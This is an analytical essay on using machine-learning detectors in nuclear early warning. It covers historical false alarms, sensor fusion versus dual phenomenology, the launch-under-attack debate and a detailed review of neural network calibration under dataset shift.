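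One possible shared cause is a real missile that isn't part of an attack. On 14 March 1980, Soviet forces on a training exercise fired submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Warning computers draw a "fan" over the area where a missile might land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that one fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m., and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended five minutes later, after the officers determined that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

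Odom thought that calling the conference was prudent. A satellite and a radar could both have detected these missiles correctly, so agreement that a launch had happened would not have ruled out a false warning of attack. The warning depended on the predicted impact point, which was wrong at first, as it was for the North Korean missile in 2022. Requiring two sensors to agree on the impact point helps only if they don't make the same mistake. The officers in March 1980 also had time to watch the missiles fly, but they took five minutes, which is more than Marsh's submarine timeline leaves after radar confirmation.

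Faulty data can also enter the system downstream of the sensors. In November 1979, someone at NORAD loaded test data that simulated a mass raid. A real raid would produce satellite and radar reports that agree, so the test data presumably included them too. A crew that saw only NORAD's processed picture could therefore have found that the conditions for high confidence were met.

The chip failure of June 1980 was easier to recognise. The chip randomly replaced zeros with twos in messages about the number of attacking missiles. At Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, a screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the command posts also received data directly from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, and those displays showed no missiles. Officers also noticed that the missile counts followed no logical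 pattern and differed between command posts.

Hart and Goldwater report that Strategic Air Command then changed its instructions to duty officers. They had been told to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, but under most conditions they now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version first. The case supports the rule, but sensor reports have to stay separate all the way to the crew's screens, because two sensors that work on different physical principles offer little protection if one computer can write both of their reports.

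### Software that merges the sensors

Designers of machine learning detectors could deliberately undo that separation, because combining sensor data usually makes a detector faster and more accurate. Richter and Tom (2026) raise this concern about China in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. China has both infrared warning satellites and large radars, so it could apply dual phenomenology. But Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the military, have worked on software that combines several sensors' measurements of a missile into one verdict. One such study came from people associated with the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang.

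When a system fuses sensor data into one verdict, crews can find it hard to trace a detection back to a particular type of sensor. A crew might see "95% missile" without knowing whether the satellite and the radar both contributed or the satellite supplied nearly all the evidence. Richter and Tom worry that operators under time pressure may rely on a confident fused verdict instead of waiting for two separate assessments. They also see a preference for speed in Chinese military writing, and cite a 2018 analysis of 904 technical texts on AI in which the main concern was missed detections.

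Richter and Tom conclude that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Journal articles show researchers' interests but don't establish which procedures warning crews follow, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders can't judge those procedures with high confidence. Chinese experts do worry about false alarms. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied their causes in infrared satellites, and a writer in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

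Fusion also doesn't have to replace the separate reports. Richter and Tom mention "dual algorithms", in which one program assesses the infrared data and another the radar data. They would also take it as a sign of dual phenomenology if fused results were only advisory. A crew could then see the satellite assessment, the radar assessment and the fused estimate side by side, and report high confidence only if the two separate assessments agreed. A similar arrangement exposed the faulty chip in 1980, when officers could compare NORAD's processed picture with the direct sensor data.

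Some fusion doesn't affect the rule. According to the Space Operations Command directive, one American squadron in Colorado combines data from several infrared sensors, which leaves radar as a separate source. The fusion software that the Defense Innovation Unit recently requested is closer to the Chinese research. Such a system is compatible with dual phenomenology only if the crew can still see what each sensor reported.

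Separate programs can still share errors. If developers train the infrared and radar detectors on the same simulated attacks, a mistake in the simulation could cause the same error in both. Their results would then no longer be independent, even though the sensors work on different physical principles. To test for this, developers would have to run both detectors on the same non-attacks and count how often both wrongly report an attack.

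## The case against resting launch decisions on any confidence level

A president can't recall a missile launched on a false warning, whether the crew reported "95%" or "high confidence". Some critics of US launch policy therefore want the president to have a way to respond that doesn't depend on trusting the first report. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) argues that machine learning makes this need more urgent.

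Critics of relying on confidence levels object to "launch under attack", the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. They say the United States adopted it in 1979 because it feared a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its Minuteman missiles in their silos. The White House gets an alert once sensor data indicate "medium or high confidence" of a threat. The president then has only minutes to decide, and may have to do so before anyone knows whether the attack is real.

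### What machine learning could hide from the crew

Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant on watch at Buckley in 2028 who has always checked warnings against the sensor's settings and raw output. New machine learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. With less than two minutes to evaluate and report the warning, the sergeant sees only that the system has identified an incoming missile. Hiding the raw data would be a design choice. Northrop Grumman, for instance, says its false-track software will keep doubtful tracks on the operator's screen.

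A crew without the raw data would have little basis for challenging a mistake. Falcone and colleagues expect mistakes partly because real launches are rare, so developers must train detectors on simulations. They also warn that a long run of correct "no attack" results could make crews overrate the detector. Those results would not show that it can detect an attack, because a detector that never sounded would also be correct whenever there was no attack.

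An adversary could also deceive the system by hiding real missiles or faking an attack. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide missiles, while a terrorist group or a weaker state might fake them to start a war between two other countries. Engineers calibrate a detector on past or simulated events, so its percentages mean little if someone has designed the input to fool it. Requiring two sensors to agree doesn't help either if an intruder can falsify both reports.

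Errors are also harder to catch when nobody can explain the software's output. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, contrasts rules-based software, which follows the same logic every time, with neural networks, which find patterns in ways that people struggle to follow. Messmer adds that a network's decision may not be repeatable, but this objection is weaker because a trained network with fixed settings normally gives the same output for the same input. Even so, a crew with two minutes couldn't work out why the network gave that output.

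Human supervision doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an error. Messmer cites the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 while human operators were supervising it. But Messmer doesn't oppose all use of AI in early warning, and thinks faster analysis might give leaders more time to de-escalate.

### Ambiguity that better software can't remove

Hayes's objection to "unambiguous" warning applies with or without AI. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction requires unambiguous information even from equipment meant to keep working throughout a nuclear war, although it expects that equipment's performance to degrade. It also provides for crews to relay data by voice if computers or data lines fail. Hayes points out that the instruction lists many ways reports can go wrong, including giving one missile two track numbers and assigning missiles to the wrong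 category.

Most of those error procedures are for theatre units, so they are weaker evidence about strategic warning. But theatre and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, and a fault in a shared satellite or station could affect both kinds of warning. Theatre operators normally have to take two separate actions to release a warning, but a site commander can reduce that to one in a crisis. Hayes fears that a regional error could now spread through the global system within minutes. As a remedy, Hayes proposes that nuclear states share their warning procedures with each other, not that they delay retaliation.

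Even a perfectly accurate detector would leave an adversary's intentions unclear. Dennis Phua distinguishes warning from interpretation in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether they were a political signal or preparation for war. Software can classify such movements in seconds, but judging what they mean and consulting allies takes longer.

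Governments often take precautions before they have reached that judgement, and Phua warns that the precautions can worsen the crisis. For example, an opponent may interpret extra surveillance as a search for targets. This complicates the case for giving crews one probability and several thresholds. In the earlier example, dispersing bombers needlessly did a fixed 10 units of harm, but when tensions are high it might also make the other side more likely to attack. Phua recommends that leaders ask whether a response is visible to others, whether it is reversible, and whether it commits them or narrows their later options.

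### An order the president can cancel

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD, proposed a reversible response he calls "decide under attack". After a warning, the president orders a retaliatory strike that will begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that take off at once and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. The president cancels the order if the warning proves false, but the strike goes ahead if the attack is real and kills the president.

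| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| No order | The president may die before ordering a response | A close call |
| Immediate launch | Missiles leave before warheads arrive | A nuclear strike by mistake |
| Delayed order | Surviving forces respond, even if the president is dead | The president cancels the strike |

Falcone and colleagues adopt the proposal and add that the president could choose which forces to prepare. Keeping bombers on the ground, for instance, would be less likely to alarm an adversary.

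Delaying a launch decision by a few hours would give the president much better evidence than any detector could supply in the first few minutes. By then any real missiles would have landed, and the United States has separate satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so the president should know whether the attack was real.

This makes a fast confidence statement less valuable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a mistaken launch and an unanswered real attack each do 1,000 units of harm, answering a real attack a few hours late does 50 units, and one cancellation in 1,000 fails.

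If the only choices are to launch now or not at all, the president should launch when the probability of attack exceeds 50%. In the earlier example of a high-confidence report, that probability was 91% with a base rate of one in a million and 9% with a base rate of one in a hundred million, so the decision would depend on the base rate. If the president can also give a delayed order, that is the best choice at any probability between about 0.1% and 95%. Both estimates are within that range, so the president would give the delayed order in either case.

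The crew would still need to distinguish an ordinary peacetime alarm, at 0.01% in the earlier example, from one that justifies an order. The president might have only minutes to give that order, especially if a submarine had fired at Washington. Winnefeld would still let a president who was certain of an attack launch immediately. Certainty is also a confidence level, so the proposal reduces reliance on early confidence statements but does not end it.

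The main danger is that the cancellation might fail. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely, since it would take a false warning, a launch order, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the loss of a president with no successor at hand. But these events could share a cause. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake a warning across several systems and then disrupt communications. They reply that other channels would still work, because no warheads had landed, and that the delay would leave time to use them. This is plausible, but if one cancellation in ten failed, the probability needed to justify a delayed order in the example would rise from 0.1% to about 9.5%.

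### The case for keeping prompt launch

Defenders of the current policy think the loss from delay could be far greater than 50 units. If it were 500, immediate launch would be the best choice above about 67%, and the difference between 9% and 91% would again affect the decision.

Adam Lowther and Derek Williams make the military argument for launch on attack in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks. They say the option's main purpose is deterrence, because a Russian leader planning a first strike can't know whether the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive. If the United States took its missiles off alert, Russia could fire, check by satellite which silos had survived, and fire again. They also expect a real attack to begin with attempts to blind the warning satellites and with cyberattacks and sabotage against command systems. Submarines in port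 and bombers, which have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991, might be lost early.

Lowther and Williams's argument was a reply to Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, who wanted to end launch under attack altogether. It applies less strongly to Winnefeld's proposal, which keeps the missiles on alert and the option to launch immediately available. But if a president chose to wait, any missiles left in their silos would be exposed to a second wave.

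The number of missiles that would survive the first wave is uncertain. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which "hundreds" of Minuteman missiles survive. Lowther and Williams report Montoya and Kemp's estimate as 100 to 200 out of 400, which probably comes from the same research.

Lowther and Williams also point out that some layer of the system caught the error in every past false alarm. That record is reassuring but short. The 1985 count included six threat assessment conferences, and six false alarms without a mistaken launch would be statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% per alarm.

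Congress asked for a study of ways to give presidents more time to decide, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly. They think a president would most likely use it to answer a limited nuclear strike in a regional war, and might then have hours or days to decide. Minutes matter most when an attack threatens to destroy US forces or cut the president off from them. They based their conclusions on 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and they call many of those conclusions subjective.

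Chambers and colleagues nevertheless agree with the sceptics that faster warning has limited value. Missile flight times are fixed, so even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. They suggest that the United States could prioritise reducing false alarms and continue to rely on several independent sources. Their view weakens the argument for using AI to gain time, though a few extra minutes could still help a president escape an attack on Washington.

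The two sides also agree that a warning doesn't require a president to launch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces can withstand an initial attack and that presidents don't have to rely on launch under attack.

### What US and Chinese leaders have said

Political commitments have focused on who makes the decision. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an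 official Chinese summary included the same point.

Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but the wording doesn't go that far. A president who orders a launch because a detector reported a 95% chance of attack has still made the decision.

Xi returned to the subject at the White House in September 2026, urging that AI stay "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The visit produced eight understandings, listed in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They include an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but none covers nuclear launch decisions.

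Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" in a decision is weaker than controlling it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

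None of these statements specifies what the human should be able to see. An officer with two minutes, a single fused verdict and no access to the raw data would still count as a human in the loop.

### The factual questions in dispute

People who favour calibrated probabilities, fixed categories or a delayed order can all support human control. Their disagreements depend largely on these questions:

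- Does a neural network's stated confidence stay accurate when conditions differ from its training data?
- How well can developers calibrate an attack detector when most of their examples of attacks are simulated?
- How much does a crisis raise the base rate, and can anyone estimate the change in time to use it?
- Can anyone check a stated probability of attack when there are almost no real attacks to compare it with?
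- Can a detector recognise an event unlike any in its training data and decline to classify it?
- Do crews make better decisions when an alarm shows how likely an attack is, or do they follow the detector too readily?
- When the detector, the crew and the computers they share can all fail, how often would the whole system report a false attack or miss a real one?

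## Do neural networks stay calibrated when conditions change?

Usually they don't. In most published tests, a neural network's accuracy falls faster than its stated confidence as its inputs drift away from the training data, so its percentages end up too high. Dataset shift is the name for any such difference between training and use. The tests described here used photographs, medical scans, satellite images and advertising records, not missile warning data.

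### How a network produces a percentage

A network that classifies events first gives each possible class a raw score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose a detector scores an event 4 for "missile", 2 for "solar glare" and 1 for "sensor noise". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so softmax gives roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. Researchers usually treat the highest figure as the network's confidence. But the formula doesn't ensure that 84% of such events turn out to be missiles, and it would produce percentages even from an untrained network's scores.

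Training has to supply that tie. Developers typically train classifiers to minimise a penalty called cross-entropy, or the logarithmic score. It rewards accurate probabilities on fresh events, but training goes over the same examples many times. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, it can keep lowering the penalty just by becoming more confident. If the event above was a missile, doubling all three scores would raise its probability from 84% to 98% and cut the penalty from 0.17 to 0.02, without making the network any better at telling missiles from glare.

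Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its log penalty on new images got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a network may therefore keep an overconfident one.

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* that mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples, can leave a network underconfident rather than overconfident.

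### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with the share of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (events in bin / all events) × |share correct − average confidence|

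Here is an invented test with 1,000 events.

| Confidence bin | Events | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 1 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 90% | 8 | 4 |

The ECE is 8%. A different choice of bins could give a different answer for the same predictions. For example, a bin might hold 500 events at 91% confidence, of which the network gets 99% right, and 500 at 99% confidence, of which it gets 91% right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero, but splitting the bin in two would reveal a gap of eight points in each half. Very narrow bins can make a network look miscalibrated by chance, because each holds few events. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased. Some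 researchers use bins with equal numbers of events, which evens out the noise, but they still have to choose how many bins to use.

For attack detection, a worse flaw is that the usual version of ECE counts only the confidence in whichever class the network rates more likely. The "sensitive, badly calibrated" detector from the first section labelled 198 events 99% likely to be attacks and the other 9,802 events 1% likely, so it is always 99% confident in either "attack" or "no attack". It is right about 99 events in the first group and 9,801 in the second, or 9,900 out of 10,000. This 99% accuracy matches its confidence, so its ECE is exactly zero, although half of its "99%" attack alarms are false.

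Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, distinguish this top-class calibration from full calibration, in which the probabilities for every class must match observed frequencies. Since even a fully calibrated detector can be useless, they prefer to compare a proper score before and after recalibration. Any improvement must come from better calibration, because recalibration can't make a network better at telling events apart. They choose the Brier score because the logarithmic score can become infinite. That may be the wrong choice for an attack detector, because the Brier score is weak on very rare events and an infinite penalty seems appropriate for giving a real attack zero probability.

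### Five remedies

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers set aside labelled events that the network has not trained on, freeze the network, and divide all its raw scores by a single number T, chosen to give the lowest log penalty on those events. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the reported chance of a missile falls from 84% to 63%. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

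Guo and colleagues tested networks on images and documents and found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, was enough to correct most of them. Before correction, most had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 10%. The 110-layer network started at 16.5%, and temperature scaling reduced that to 1.3%. A much older five-layer design started at 4.9% on the same photographs, which fits their observation that bigger networks tend to be more overconfident. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5% because it fitted the quirks of the examples set aside for calibration.

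Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Engineers sort the set-aside events by score and mark each 1 if it was real and 0 if it wasn't. Wherever a higher-scoring event has a lower value than the one before it, they replace both values with their average, and they repeat this until the values never fall. Outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The resulting probabilities rise in steps, and the lowest and highest steps can be dangerous. In this example, two real events at the top are enough for the detector to report 100%.

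In nearly 2,000 experiments without deliberate dataset shift, Berta and colleagues found that smooth corrections beat staircases and other binned methods. In 832 two-class experiments with older kinds of model and tabular data, no recalibration method consistently improved the probabilities, and some made them worse. Recalibration helped much more with networks that classify images.

Label smoothing acts during training. Instead of telling the network that the right class has probability 1, developers use a slightly softer target:

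target = (1 − λ) × label + λ / number of classes

With two classes and λ = 0.05, label smoothing sets the training targets at 97.5% and 2.5%, so the network gains nothing by pushing its confidence towards 100%. But it also teaches the network to give plainly harmless events about a 2.5% chance of being an attack, which is far too high if one event in a million is an attack. An attack detector trained this way would have to be recalibrated afterwards.

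An ensemble averages the probabilities from a group of networks, usually trained from different random starting points. The networks tend to give similar probabilities for familiar inputs and more varied ones for strange inputs, where training has constrained them less. If five networks put the chance of a missile at 99%, 95%, 60%, 30% and 10%, the ensemble's output is about 59%. An ensemble needs several times as much computing as a single network, and it doesn't help when all its networks make the same mistake.

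The last remedy adds unrelated data to the recalibration. An engineer might mix pictures of fabric and tree bark into a set of chest X-rays, label each texture picture as equally likely to belong to every class, and then fit the temperature as usual. A network is often confident about such pictures without good reason, so the fit produces a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. In a two-class attack detector, the label would be a 50% chance of attack. Using the base rate of attacks instead might make more sense, but it would need its own tests.

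### Experiments with distorted data

Guo and colleagues assumed that the events a network meets after recalibration come from the same source as the events used to recalibrate it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when the sources differ. They trained networks on ordinary photographs, recalibrated some of them on other ordinary photographs, and then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The photographs came from CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes).

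They also tested a network that predicted clicks on advertisements, using 37 million records. They simulated shift by replacing some of the categories in each record with random ones.

The table gives ECE across all the shifted versions of each dataset. The worst quarter of versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Dataset | Figure | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
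|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements | Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advertisements | Upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data. On photographs, temperature scaling still helped, but it helped less as the distortion grew. Ensembles held up best, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain of a larger one. On advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction at all. The ensemble predicted clicks better but was no better calibrated.

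Some newer networks became better calibrated when tested on new photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent designs were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for an older, less accurate design. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the recent designs' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older designs' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

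This apparent robustness comes partly from two errors cancelling. Shift makes networks more confident relative to their accuracy, and these networks started with too little confidence. Recalibrating them on familiar photographs removes that initial underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of shift. Under the most severe distortions, EVA, one of the recent networks, had an ECE 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. The advantage of recent designs also did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where the older convolutional type of network was better calibrated than the newer transformer type, regardless of generation.

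### Tests on changes that occur naturally

Artificial blur is a convenient test, but real changes in conditions are messier. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world shifts. In five of the tasks, the equipment, the laboratory or the place changed.

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
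|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | 169,758 from one scanner | Five other scanners, plus a second image type from the first |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 129,732 from one collection | 25,000 from another |
| Diabetic eye disease | 35,126 from one collection | 5,406 from two others |
| Tissue slides | 272,192 from three hospitals | 119,958 from two others |
| Animals in wildlife cameras | 129,809 | 57,752 from other locations |

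Two other tasks trained networks on some subgroups of each class and tested them on others. The eighth task trained them on photographs and tested them on paintings, sketches and other kinds of images. Roschewitz and colleagues combined five training methods with ten ways of recalibrating the networks after training, and scored the results with ECE and the Brier score.

For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data gave the best calibration on all eight tasks when conditions changed. A texture set about a tenth the size of the ordinary recalibration set worked well, and it made no difference whether the task resembled the textures.

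That result also weakens the case for energy-based scaling, a method designed specifically for shift that sets a separate temperature for each image. Its inventors had reported excellent results on distorted photographs, but the method needs unrelated pictures to work. When Roschewitz and colleagues used the same pictures with plain temperature scaling, it did at least as well. A second method, which adjusts confidence by how far an image lies from the training images, improved calibration a good deal on mammograms, worsened it in some combinations on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks.

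Training methods mattered mainly when nobody recalibrated the network afterwards. Label smoothing combined with a penalty on overconfident outputs gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary training. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. A foundation model is a network already trained on a very large general collection, and fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both on familiar images and under shift. A comparison of two networks of the same size and design suggested that the earlier training caused the improvement. Combining only three fine-tuned networks in an ensemble improved calibration further.

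On five tasks, the methods that did best under shift tended to do worse on familiar data. For ensembles, recalibrating each network before averaging gave lower error on shifted images, while recalibrating the average gave lower error on familiar images for five tasks. Using unrelated pictures, which helped single networks so much, often harmed ensembles. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the extra correction probably lowers it too far.

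This trade-off is awkward for a warning centre because nearly all its events are ordinary. A detector tuned for unusual conditions would give slightly worse percentages on almost every shift. It would give better ones on the rare day that matters, but only if conditions that day resemble those the designers tested.

### Satellite images

A more recent study is closer to missile warning, and its results are worse. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. They kept each network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, a common approach. On clear pictures, ECE averaged less than 4%. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the networks that had learned from satellite and aerial imagery had an average ECE of 40.0%. After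 temperature scaling on clear pictures, that average was 40.3%.

Networks trained on everyday photographs were better calibrated under the same cloud, with an ECE of about 24%, so training on satellite images didn't protect calibration. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite networks' internal description of a picture barely changes when cloud or noise degrades it, which leaves the classifier on top with no cue to lower its confidence. They present this as a hypothesis because the two groups of networks also differ in size and design.

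The study contradicts Roschewitz and colleagues less than it seems to. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned their foundation models throughout and compared them with networks trained from scratch, whereas Lehmann and colleagues compared fixed foundation models with one another under harsher, artificial damage. Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged separate networks, while Lehmann and colleagues averaged five small classifiers on top of one network, so all five shared that network's errors. These smaller ensembles take less computation, and they helped partially at the middle level of cloud. For one network, averaging lowered ECE by 2.6 points at that level but raised it by 2.7 points at the highest level.

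A Gaussian process, another type of classifier, showed a harsher version of the same trade-off between familiar and shifted data. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures, to about 11%.

The networks with the best calibration on clear pictures were not the best under cloud, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. This may be the most useful finding for a buyer, because an acceptance test in normal conditions would be a poor way to choose a detector for abnormal ones. Calibration tests are also rare. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on satellite-image foundation models and found no calibration measure in any of them.

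Researchers keep developing better training methods. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents one that had a lower ECE than most rivals at every level of distortion on two datasets of small photographs. Energy-based scaling also did very well on that kind of benchmark, but it did less well when Roschewitz and colleagues tested it on natural shifts.

### Three kinds of change

"Shift" covers several changes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

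| What changes | What stays the same | Example in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | The chance that an event with a given reading is an attack | In one season, more readings come from low sun angles |
| The base rate (prior shift) | What attacks and non-attacks look like to the sensors | A crisis makes attack more likely |
| The meaning of the inputs (concept shift) | Possibly everything the sensors can see | A site that launched only satellites begins to launch weapons |

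If only the base rate changes, and the new rate is known, Bayes' rule can be used to correct the detector's confidence. The detector needs new labelled examples if the same signal comes to mean something different, because the old examples would now train it to give wrong answers.

A calibrated detector can become miscalibrated when the mix of events changes, even if the same reading is still just as likely to come from a real attack. This wouldn't happen to a detector that gave the exact probability for every reading, but a calibrated detector only has to be right on average, and a new mix of events changes the average. Suppose a detector gives 70% to both high-altitude tracks, of which 90% prove real, and low-altitude tracks, of which 50% do. If the two are equally common, 70% is correct. In a month with only low-altitude tracks, half of the events labelled 70% are real.

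Real-world changes often happen together. In the chest X-ray task, the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all differed between the two collections. This makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* cautions against concluding that the meaning has changed merely because one correction for changed inputs didn't work, since the correction may have been a bad estimate.

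### Why old data can't guarantee new probabilities

No recalibration method can guarantee calibration after an arbitrary change, however much old data it uses. For example, if a sensor produces a reading that never appears in the old data, attacks might make up 90% of the events with that reading or only 10%, and the old data would fit both possibilities equally well.

Recalibrating a detector on old data can't guarantee that its confidence will be accurate when conditions change. Suppose the detector encounters a new kind of sensor reading, which comes from a real attack 90% of the time in one possible future and 10% of the time in another. The old data is the same in both futures, so the detector must give the same confidence in both. If it gives 90%, it is right in the first future and wrong by 80 points in the second. Giving 50% minimizes the worst-case error, but is still wrong by 40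 points in either future. More old data wouldn't help, because it would also be the same in both. The argument also applies to familiar readings if the proportion that come from real attacks can change.

New sensor readings, even without labels, would show that the inputs had changed, and designers could set the detector to leave unfamiliar events unclassified. But unlabelled readings can't distinguish the two futures, because the readings are the same in both. Any guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

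### A guarantee when only the inputs change

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee of this kind. Its output is a set of possible answers that contains the truth with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. One common version works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled events that the network has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class.
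3. Put the scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new event, include every class whose misfit score would be 0.8 or less, which means every class with a probability of at least 20%.

If the new event comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true class. The network doesn't have to be calibrated for this to hold, but a badly calibrated or insensitive one produces more sets that contain both "attack" and "no attack".

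The reasoning fails when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 80% of the set-aside events had clear skies and 20% had glare, and the cutoff includes the correct answer for 97.5% of clear-sky events but only 60% of glare events, for an average of 90%. If half the events the detector sees in use have glare, the average drops to about 79%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that weighting the set-aside events restores the guarantee. Each event's weight is a likelihood ratio:

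weight = how common such an input is in use / how common it was among the set-aside events

In the example, a glare event gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a clear-sky event gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so events that resemble current conditions count for more. The designer then chooses the cutoff that covers 90% of the total weight, including the weight of the new event, whose score is treated as infinite.

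Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 90%. When the mix of inputs stayed the same, the ranges from ordinary conformal prediction contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When they changed the mix, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting the data correctly for the change brought it back to 90.8%.

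The results varied more from one split to the next, however, because weighting shrinks the effective sample size. A standard estimate of that size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 set-aside events in the glare example, it is 640. Larger weights shrink the effective sample more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, a 2026 paper, gives an example in which one group has a weight of 21, so any bound based on the largest weight effectively divides the sample size by 21.

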